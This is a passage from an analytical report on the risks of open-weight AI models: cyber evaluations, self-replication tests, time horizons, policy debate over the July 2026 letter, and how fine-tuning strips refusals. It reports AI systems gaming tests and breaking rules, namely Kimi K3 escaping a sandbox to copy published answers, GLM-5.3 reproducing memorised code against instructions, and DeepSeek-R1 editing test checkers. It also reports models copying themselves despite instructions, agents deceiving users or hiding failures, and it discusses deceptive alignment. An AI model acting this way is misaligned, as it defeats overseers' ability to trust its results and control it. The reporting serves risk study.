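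Results also depend on the type of task. The Israeli company A Security tested models on finding flaws that it had planted in web applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating all five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A Security ran every model in a four-agent system it had built and gave each the same 100 leads. This is useful evidence about web flaws, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was also among the models that scored zero on Anthropic's internal exploit test. Finding a flaw in a website from a list of leads is much easier than taking control of a well-protected program.

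### Memorised code

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had probably seen much of the original code in training. Irregular reviewed a sample of successful runs and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of them, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes as confirmation of something the model had already found.

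Such a score probably overstates how well a model would find unknown flaws in real software. A model that has memorized the original code can detect what the evaluators changed, but this doesn't help it find a real unknown flaw, which is already in the original. Irregular has seen closed models use memorized code this way too, so memorization doesn't necessarily make open-weight models look better by comparison.

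A model such as GLM-5.3 still has a lot of widely used code memorized when it runs offline, because this knowledge is stored in its weights. A Security avoided the problem by creating new applications for its test, and Anthropic's browser session avoided it because nobody had published those flaws.

### Has GLM-5.3 crossed a threshold?

Anthropic's browser session is fairly strong evidence that GLM-5.3 meets the part of OpenAI's High threshold that covers automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Browser flaws are valuable, the model found several, and it did most of the work needed to turn them into an attack. A strict reader could object that an expert still chose the target and that a few successful sessions don't show reliability. Settling that objection would take repeated trials on many programs, but a careful developer couldn't rule High out on the existing evidence.

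The evidence is weaker for the other part, automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The Last Ones has no active defenders or security software, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also made sure that the attack can be completed, and they let the model start inside the network. K3's single completion therefore shows that it can carry out a long attack on a vulnerable network, but a competent security team might have stopped it at an early step. A Security's web applications did have firewalls and limits on repeated requests, and the open-weight models coped well with both. But these automatic defences are much easier to get past than a person who notices something odd and disconnects a machine.

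Critical is much further away. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 100% for Astra, the model that OpenAI classed as Critical.

Other evaluators don't formally say whether open-weight models have reached a threshold. UK AISI and CAISI report the models' scores and how far they lag, but don't classify them. Anthropic describes GLM-5.3 as a turning point, meaning that the model can build complete exploits on its own. That description is based on a comparison with Mythos Preview, not on a formal threshold.

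The tests could also understate the danger. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which it expects slightly lowered their scores. Retraining could improve the models further, as it did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The ranges also test what a model does alone, whereas a criminal group has people who can correct the model's mistakes.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks this last point matters more than the race at the frontier. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that no single difficult task holds cybercrime back, so criminals gain most from private AI agents that help with many ordinary tasks. A hacker could supervise several agents at once as they broke into networks and spread through them, and no provider would see it. If Saxe is right, a model much less capable than Mythos Preview could already do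 a lot of damage, and GLM-5.2 has been available since June. The published tests can't show whether he is right, because they measure which attacks a model can finish, not how many more an experienced criminal could carry out with its help.

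## Can open-weight models act dangerously without a person directing them?

Open-weight models sometimes do things their users have forbidden, but there is no public evidence of one escaping its operator's control and keeping itself running. Most of the misbehaviour testers have recorded is cheating on tasks. Misbehaviour matters for local use because it can happen even when the user means no harm. A model whose own conduct can cause harm needs to be aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its users and developers intend.

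To cause harm without a person directing it, a model needs the ability to carry out the act, an inclination to try it unasked, and the opportunity. Opportunity depends on the model's surroundings, such as whether it has internet access or the user's passwords. Most tests measure only ability. For example, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network, but NIST (2026) describes this as something the model can do when someone directs it and gives it access.

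### Can a model copy itself?

An operator who shuts down one copy of a model may not know about others. If a closed model copied itself to an outside machine, its weights would also have leaked. An open-weight model's weights are already public, so the extra danger is a copy that runs unsupervised.

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models could make separate, working copies of themselves. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. But the set-up made copying easy. The researchers told the models to replicate, gave them software for running commands and kept the weights on the same machine. The models didn't have to break into another computer or pay for one.

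Shanghai AI Laboratory's February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds a test in which copying wasn't the stated goal. Each model ran as a service on a cluster of linked computers. The testers told it to keep the service available while an automated process kept shutting down running copies to free up resources. Starting more copies in the same place helped only briefly, because the process shut those down too. To succeed, the model had to set up a separate service that the process didn't affect.

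| Open-weight model | Started at least one copy | Set up a separate service | Started more than three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
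| Qwen2.5 32B | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B, with or without reasoning | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 100% | 10% | 70% |

The best closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded 70% of the time without extended reasoning and 40% with it. The two models from the Fudan experiments did much worse here than they had when researchers told them to copy themselves. Llama 3.1 70B never started a copy, and Qwen2.5 72B kept adding copies where the process was removing them.

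The Shanghai report overstates a success by treating it as an escape from an "existential threat". The testers had told the models to keep the service running, so setting up a new one was a sensible way to do that. It was also simple, because the cluster already had the software and the models had permission to start it. DeepSeek-V3's 50% success rate is therefore stronger evidence that it could do this than that it was inclined to.

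The last column shows a more practical worry. Mistral Small started more than three copies in 70% of attempts and never solved the problem. An agent with broad permissions could crowd out other services this way without planning to escape. In the laboratory's earlier load-balancing test, the threat of a shutdown could lead models to copy themselves despite instructions not to, which is some evidence that they are also inclined to do this.

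All the models in the table date from 2024 or 2025. The laboratory tested newer ones, including GLM-4.7, for other risks but lists no results for them here. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are much better agents, so the zeros in the table aren't good evidence about them.

However, the newest models are harder to move. A 4-bit copy of GLM-5.3 is 467 GB, which would take more than ten hours to send over a 100-megabit connection. The copy would then need a machine with enough memory to run it. A model could rent one, but it would need money and an account.

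### How long a task can open-weight models finish?

A model that had got away from its operator would have to do a lot of work without help, such as finding computers, paying for them and repairing whatever broke. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures something related. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which we can write as:

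p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the human task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimated a horizon of 31 minutes for DeepSeek-R1-0528, and its figures imply a β of about 0.65. The curve predicts success on about 80% of four-minute tasks and 21% of four-hour ones.

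A horizon of two hours describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can run by itself. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people.

| Model | Weights | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Open | September 2024 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated version) | Closed | October 2024 | 29 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | December 2024 | 18 minutes |
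| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | January 2025 | 27 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 54 minutes |
| o3 | Closed | April 2025 | 92 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Open | May 2025 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 137 minutes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | November 2025 | 58 minutes |

The Kimi figure comes from *how far behind are open models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Kimi K2 Thinking roughly matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nine months older, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 roughly matched a Claude model seven months older. These lags are rough because the margins of error are wide (13 to 64 minutes for R1-0528). METR also spent only about one working day trying to get the best performance from each DeepSeek and Qwen model, so it may have underestimated them.

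The latest estimate puts open models much closer to closed ones. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports an analysis of METR's data by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. In September 2026 Mozilla put the time horizon of closed models at 8 to 12 hours and open models about 4.4 months behind, which implies a horizon of roughly four to seven hours for open models.

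That estimate probably relies on extending an old trend. In early September, METR's update log listed no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking. Starting from that model's 58 minutes and doubling every 3.9 months (Mozilla's rate for open models) gives about five and a half hours by September, in the middle of the implied range.

The trend may also be too steep. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Open-weight models made much of their measured progress in this easier range. Newer ones such as GLM-5.3 may well have reached time horizons of several hours, but this data can't confirm it.

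The lag Mozilla reports also applies to hosted models. The best open model that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis index, so a copy on a home computer probably has a shorter time horizon.

Even a time horizon of several hours on METR's tasks wouldn't show that a model could keep itself running without help. Those tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Keeping a hidden copy running would be very messy, and people would be trying to stop it.

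### Could an open-weight model speed up AI research?

Developers set thresholds for AI research because a model that greatly speeds it up could soon lead to far more dangerous models. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be far below this threshold. According to PulseAugur's automated summary of METR's early tests, DeepSeek-R1 performs about as well as GPT-4o on AI research tasks. Nobody appears to have published a formal assessment of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 against such a threshold.

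Closed models may already have crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a November 2026 METR investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

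That result depends on Anthropic's expert staff and huge computing resources as well as the model's weights. An open-weight model with similar abilities could help a rival laboratory similarly, but it couldn't achieve the same result alone on an offline desktop, where it would have almost no computing power for experiments.

Models also remain weak at some of the judgement that research requires. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's latest tests of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. A model that needs people to choose its experiments can still speed up their work, but it is much less able to run a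 research programme by itself.

### What have models done that nobody asked for?

In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had left a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. Frontier was testing the model's skill at defending computer systems, and a configuration mistake had allowed internet access. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) describes how the model found the test's published answers online and used them instead of solving the problem. The model didn't attack any outside system.

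Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, argued that the model lacked the internal restraint to ignore the shortcut. That criticism is fair, but the incident is weak evidence of a dangerous inclination. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, Frontier had expected the sandbox to prevent outside access, which isn't the same as telling the model to stay offline. Frontier's researchers called the behaviour specification gaming, or achieving the measured goal without doing the task as intended.

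Closed models behaved worse that summer. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* points out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic went on to hack outside companies. But some of those models were unreleased and others had their safeguards deliberately lowered by testers, while the Kimi K3 that escaped was the version anyone could download.

Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 are better evidence that an open-weight model will break a rule. Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers.

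Open-weight models have tried to cheat on tests since at least mid-2025, when DeepSeek-R1-0528 did so in at least 15 of 1,048 runs in METR's tests, or about 1.4%. Models sometimes changed the code that checked their work, although METR had told them not to. None of the attempts earned full marks.

In September 2026, Reuters looked for wider evidence and found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents using Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions, according to The Straits Times. Reuters found no evidence that any of the agents had independently escaped its operator's control. That is reassuring about the past, but no provider monitors a self-hosted agent, so an incident could easily go unreported.

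An agent can also follow instructions from someone other than its user. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Shanghai AI Laboratory tried 30 such attacks on four open-weight models in OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Qwen3 32B followed the hidden instructions in 16 cases and MiniMax-M2.1 in one. Qwen3 32B is small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, so some of the models easiest to run at home may also be the most vulnerable to these attacks.

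### Could a model hide a bad goal during training?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* calls it deceptive alignment when a model behaves well only during training. Such a model would be harder to detect than one that cheats on tests.

If a model has picked up a goal that its developer would want to remove, and it can predict that acting on the goal would earn a low score, it could behave well during training so that the goal isn't removed. The developer would see good scores and might publish the weights of a model that still has the goal.

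A model can cheat simply to get a correct answer, so GLM-5.3's rule-breaking isn't evidence of such a goal. Developers could miss one, and so could anyone who fine-tunes a model at home, because fine-tuning is also training and is usually done there with far fewer checks than a developer would run.

### Which of the three does a missing network remove?

Disconnecting a computer mainly removes a model's opportunities to act dangerously. Without a network connection, the model can't copy itself to a rented server, look up a test's answers or message anyone. It also can't read a malicious web page, although a document the user has saved could still contain hidden instructions.

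Running a model offline cuts off web search, which reduces its ability only slightly, and doesn't change the goals and habits stored in its weights. GLM-5.3 would still be inclined to break the rule about memorised code, and a model that changes its tests could still do so on an offline laptop. If an agent that can edit a user's files makes faulty software appear to pass its tests, the user may later install that software on a connected machine.

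## Have open-weight models reached the level at which closed models were restricted?

Open-weight models have reached that level in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the first model OpenAI rated High for hacking, and GLM-5.3 is close to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not make generally available. Open-weight models have probably reached that level in biology too, but this conclusion depends more on estimates of how far they lag behind closed models than on direct comparisons with the restricted models.

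The argument's two premises are that developers put extra safeguards around certain closed models and that later open-weight models are at least as capable. If both are true, some open-weight models have reached the level at which developers thought extra safeguards were necessary. This wouldn't show that the open-weight models are dangerous, because developers restricted most of the closed models without having shown that those were dangerous.

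### Why developers restricted five closed models

| Closed model | Date | Area | Developer's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model needed stronger protections |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Biology and chemistry | Precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm |
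| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Biology and chemistry | The same |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Cybersecurity | Precaution, without definitive evidence that it could fully automate attacks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Cybersecurity | It could build complete exploits by itself |

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to apply stronger protections, called ASL-3, if a model reached a threshold or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 hadn't needed these protections, but Opus 4 did so much better on the key tests that Anthropic could no longer rule out that it needed them.

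OpenAI reasoned similarly. In the ChatGPT agent system card, it wrote that it was treating the model as High as a precaution, and it used almost the same words for GPT-5 a few weeks later. ChatGPT agent did about as well on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests as o3, which OpenAI had released in April without classifying it as High. So the decision to classify ChatGPT agent as High in July seems to reflect greater caution at least as much as greater ability.

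The cyber classification of GPT-5.3-Codex was also a precaution. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI added automated monitoring and limited the model's advanced abilities to trusted users.

Mythos Preview is the exception, because Anthropic acted on an ability it had already observed. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, withheld it from commercial release and offered it for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The aim was to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models. Fasano and colleagues write that defenders in the programme found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

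### Adding the lag to the dates

A simple way to predict when open-weight models would catch up is to add the lag to each date:

month of catching up = month of restriction + lag

According to the UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. AISI took this figure from outside data, not from its own tests of dangerous capabilities.

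| Closed model | Restricted | With a 4-month lag | With an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | November 2025 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August 2026 | December 2026 |

We can check the last two rows against test results. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.3-Codex on narrow hacking tasks. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, wrote complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. Both models arrived at the early end of the predicted range.

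The biology rows are harder to check because nobody appears to have published a comparison of a 2026 open-weight model with Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent on the tests that led to their classification. The best substitute is a comparison of overall ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, seven months after Opus 4, five after ChatGPT agent and four after GPT-5. GLM-5.2 should therefore be well past all three in overall ability.

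Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's general index puts the lag at about four months for 2026, though with a generous definition of catching up. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports August scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 60 points for both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The open models may be further behind than these small gaps suggest. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 for benchmarks in a way that made it worse at other things. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but CAISI's testing also suggests that public benchmarks can overstate an open model's ability, since GLM-5.2 did much worse on CAISI's private software test than on a public one.

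### Does overall ability carry over to biology?

A model's overall score doesn't reliably predict even its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 have the same overall score, but GLM-5.3 is much better at writing exploits. Judging Kimi K3's exploit-writing skill by its overall score would have badly overestimated it. The UK AI Security Institute also warns against using its cyber results to judge a model's other abilities.

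CAISI's overall scale gives little information about models' abilities in biology. Of its 15 benchmarks, four test hacking, three test software engineering and three test mathematics. The other five cover science and general knowledge, and none tests laboratory work or virology.

The science results suggest that the lag in biology could be shorter or longer than the overall lag. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-level science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%, a difference that could be noise. GPT-5.5 came out four months after GPT-5.2, so GLM-5.2 looks less far behind here than it does overall. But GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built from the same base model, is weak at recalling facts, with 34% accuracy on the AA-Omniscience knowledge test, well below other leading models. Troubleshooting a virology experiment takes both reasoning and knowledge of obscure facts, so we can't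 tell from these scores whether the smaller gap on science problems or the weak recall matters more.

The argument can hold despite much of this uncertainty because so much time has passed. GLM-5.2 came out 13 months after Opus 4 and 11 months after ChatGPT agent. For it to be weaker than both at biology, its lag would have to be more than 13 months, over twice the four to six months that the available biology tests suggest. It is unlikely that every leading open-weight model lags that far, though one might if its training had an unusual gap, for example because its developer filtered out virology papers.

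Although ChatGPT agent is older than GLM-5.2, the two are hard to compare directly because OpenAI classified a product that could browse the web and use a terminal. An offline copy of GLM-5.2 can't browse the web. A fair comparison would give the open-weight model similar tools, which a self-hosting user can do.

### What can a precaution prove?

Anthropic's 2025 rule required protections for a model unless its developer could show that it was safe. A developer that followed the rule would have to protect an open-weight model that matches Opus 4, even if neither model could help anyone build a weapon.

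Later evidence about the restricted models is mildly reassuring, because the laboratory trial of Claude 4 models and o3 found no significant benefit for novices. If an open-weight model is only as capable as Opus 4, this is some reason to think the 2025 precautions came earlier than necessary. The result is much less reassuring about GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, which came out more than a year after Opus 4.

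Developers also set different thresholds. In spring 2025, Google and OpenAI were selling Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 without the extra biological safeguards that Anthropic applied to Opus 4, although both models had outscored most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that anyone could confidently rule out dangerous help from either model, and estimated perhaps a 35% chance that o3, if well elicited, was above the threshold for such help. The level at which closed models were restricted is therefore a range, and the argument is most convincing for open-weight models above the whole range.

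gpt-oss shows how much depends on where in that range the line falls. After malicious fine-tuning it roughly matched o3 on outside biology tests, and o3 roughly matched ChatGPT agent on OpenAI's own. OpenAI restricted ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and published gpt-oss in August, having judged that it didn't reach High. The two decisions are consistent, since o3 was still clearly ahead of gpt-oss at troubleshooting. But a slightly stricter judgement would have put gpt-oss on the other side of the line.

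The cyber comparison is stronger because evaluators ran the restricted model and the open one on the same test and found the same ability in both. Even so, that ability can become less dangerous after the restriction begins. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to give defenders time, and they had just under five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The more of those 10,000 flaws they had fixed by then, the less an attacker could do with an equally capable model. Biology has no equivalent of a software update that protects people within weeks.

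### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models started a public argument. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The letter had 77 signatories when Anthropic replied three days later, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or software to people who run open models.

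The signatories accept that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also argue that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can inspect, and warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Their best example is the Hugging Face break-in, which the company investigated with GLM-5.2 after closed models' filters blocked its staff. The defenders benefited from an open model whose hacking ability was at a level OpenAI had restricted. But the investigators' problem was access, which a developer can also provide by giving approved defenders a closed model with fewer filters. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman tells companies to apply for OpenAI's version of this access before they need it. That helps organisations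 that apply early and are approved, but others would still need an open model in an emergency.

The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Anthropic and OpenAI took most of the precautions in the table before anyone had demonstrated harm, so the two approaches conflict, even though OpenAI signed the letter. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when a developer can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, but much riskier when nobody can recall the weights.

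### Amodei's reply and Brockman's warning

In a reply published by Anthropic on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would instead restrict China's access to advanced chips, crack down on large-scale distillation of American models, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

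Amodei disagrees with the letter most sharply over whether wide access favours defenders. His main example is biology, where he fears a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deliver even in the best case. This is a good reason not to generalise from the Hugging Face case, since finding and fixing software flaws is much faster than vaccinating a population.

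The mandatory testing Amodei proposes could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any model that fails, because an open developer may have no safeguard that would survive the release. He mentions new training methods that might avoid this, and says testing should settle whether they work. He also concedes that the tests would have to be global and include China to be effective.

There is some common ground on testing. Clark describes a proposal from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for a standards body to which developers would submit leading models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Google also signed the letter. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise rejects both a ban on Chinese models and inaction, but puts more emphasis on slowing down Chinese developers.

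Greg Brockman's warning of 17 August was about the timing of a model release due at the end of that month. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* points out that his post linked to GLM-5.3 without naming it. Brockman urged companies to use AI on their own systems immediately, but didn't ask for the release to be stopped. He said a publicly available OpenAI model had found 13 security issues on his simple personal website in about 15 minutes and then fixed them within an hour.

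The months since then have partly tested his warning. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and little had changed, so an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine. A run of serious software flaws and a multi-billion-dollar theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the view that open models speed up an existing trend, but he admits he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. The events don't settle the matter. Two months without a catastrophe is a short trial, and a surge in disclosures could mean that the head start is working, since defenders also use AI to find flaws.

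### Could the benefits outweigh the deaths?

In 2025, soon after Anthropic restricted Opus 4, Greenblatt made an unusually explicit attempt to weigh the two sides. He estimated that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year, in expectation, than if no such model had open weights and closed models had good safeguards.

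Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points:

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year

Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year requires the annual chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, or some chance of a much worse one. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent people would attempt an attack. Valuing each death at $1 million to $10 million, he estimates the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large.

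He nevertheless thinks releasing these models would probably do more good than harm, because he puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at roughly 30%. Researchers outside AI companies can retrain an open model and study its internal workings, which may help prevent a takeover, and wider access may make the public take AI more seriously. If a takeover killed all of the about 8 billion people alive, a release that cut the chance of a takeover by 1 in 80,000 would make up for the 100,000 deaths expected in a year.

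That low bar also weakens the argument, because nobody can measure such a small change in takeover risk. Nobody can be confident that a release would lower the risk at all, since open weights also help people build more capable models. Critics added that safety researchers had barely used the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and mostly worked with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. If that is still true, developers could provide much of the research benefit by publishing small models and keeping the most capable ones closed.

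Greenblatt wouldn't campaign for such releases, which he describes as accepting many deaths for an uncertain benefit, but he thinks people worried mainly about an AI takeover shouldn't campaign against them either. He wants developers to test for the danger, remove virology from the training data and support better screening of DNA orders.

He also expects open releases to become harmful on balance once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times, copy themselves and survive without help, or contribute to research on new biological weapons. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which suggests that closed models may already be near the first of these thresholds.

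## Do safeguards hold once users have the weights?

Refusals don't hold, because a user who has the weights can cheaply remove the refusals with little loss of the model's ability. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a much more durable safeguard, but it can also be undone. The largest language model in the main published studies of this method is less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3. Filtering the data this way probably works better for biology than for hacking.

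### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses trillions of tokens of text. Developers usually teach it to refuse harmful requests afterwards, with far less training. This later training changes which requests the model answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place, which is why gpt-oss-120b kept its general abilities when OpenAI removed its refusals.

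Someone with a downloaded copy of a model can change the model itself, rather than only trying different prompts, which is normally all a hosted model allows. RAND's Steph Guerra said in October 2026 that removing the safeguards from the models RAND had tested was "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors. Guerra didn't say how much ability the models lost, so the gpt-oss result is better evidence on that question.

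Z.ai and Concordia AI also acknowledge in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. They add that the largest models are harder to modify because doing so takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

Only one person has to remove a model's refusals. Anyone can then download the modified copy, and needs only enough memory to run it. Transformer reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of modified models of this kind, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

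People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Z.ai and Concordia AI cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models less safe. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore weaken the model's safeguards without noticing.

### What unmodified models refuse

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 two kinds of cyber task. The first was a set of 30 openly malicious requests. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

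The second was the set of ten exploit-development tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious.

GLM-5.2 also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than American models, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. Some of the gap with the American models may come from their system-level safeguards, which CAISI left on for this test. The comparison therefore shows how much help the public could get from each model, but not which developer was better at training its model to refuse.

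According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's cyber or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, but both results could be right if SaferAI's tasks, like the exploit-development ones, didn't state a malicious purpose. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 also helped with exploit development and offensive operations in the joint British and American assessment.

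CAISI calls its results a lower bound because it measured how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts alone. Someone who first removes the model's refusals will find it at least as easy to misuse, and probably much easier. GLM-5.2's good score on openly malicious requests is therefore reassuring about casual users who download the original version, but not about anyone willing to look for a modified one.

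Closed models' safeguards fail too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request. However, the developers can still patch these vulnerabilities.

### Training a model to resist changes

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive further training. They usually measure success by how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model processes a small batch of examples. A forum post, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, says that ordinary refusals withstand a few steps and that a specialised method called TAR withstands hundreds.

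Continuing for hundreds of steps adds little burden, because someone who can run 100 steps already has the hardware, software and skill to run thousands. According to the forum post, AI agents are also making that skill easier to acquire, since a capable agent can help with the engineering.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could undo the effects of these methods. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this require a lot of training and data. Guerra doubts that developers will ever make a model fully resistant to tampering.

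These methods probably fail because developers apply them after the model has already learned the dangerous material. They mostly suppress the knowledge without erasing it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning about biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to those threats.

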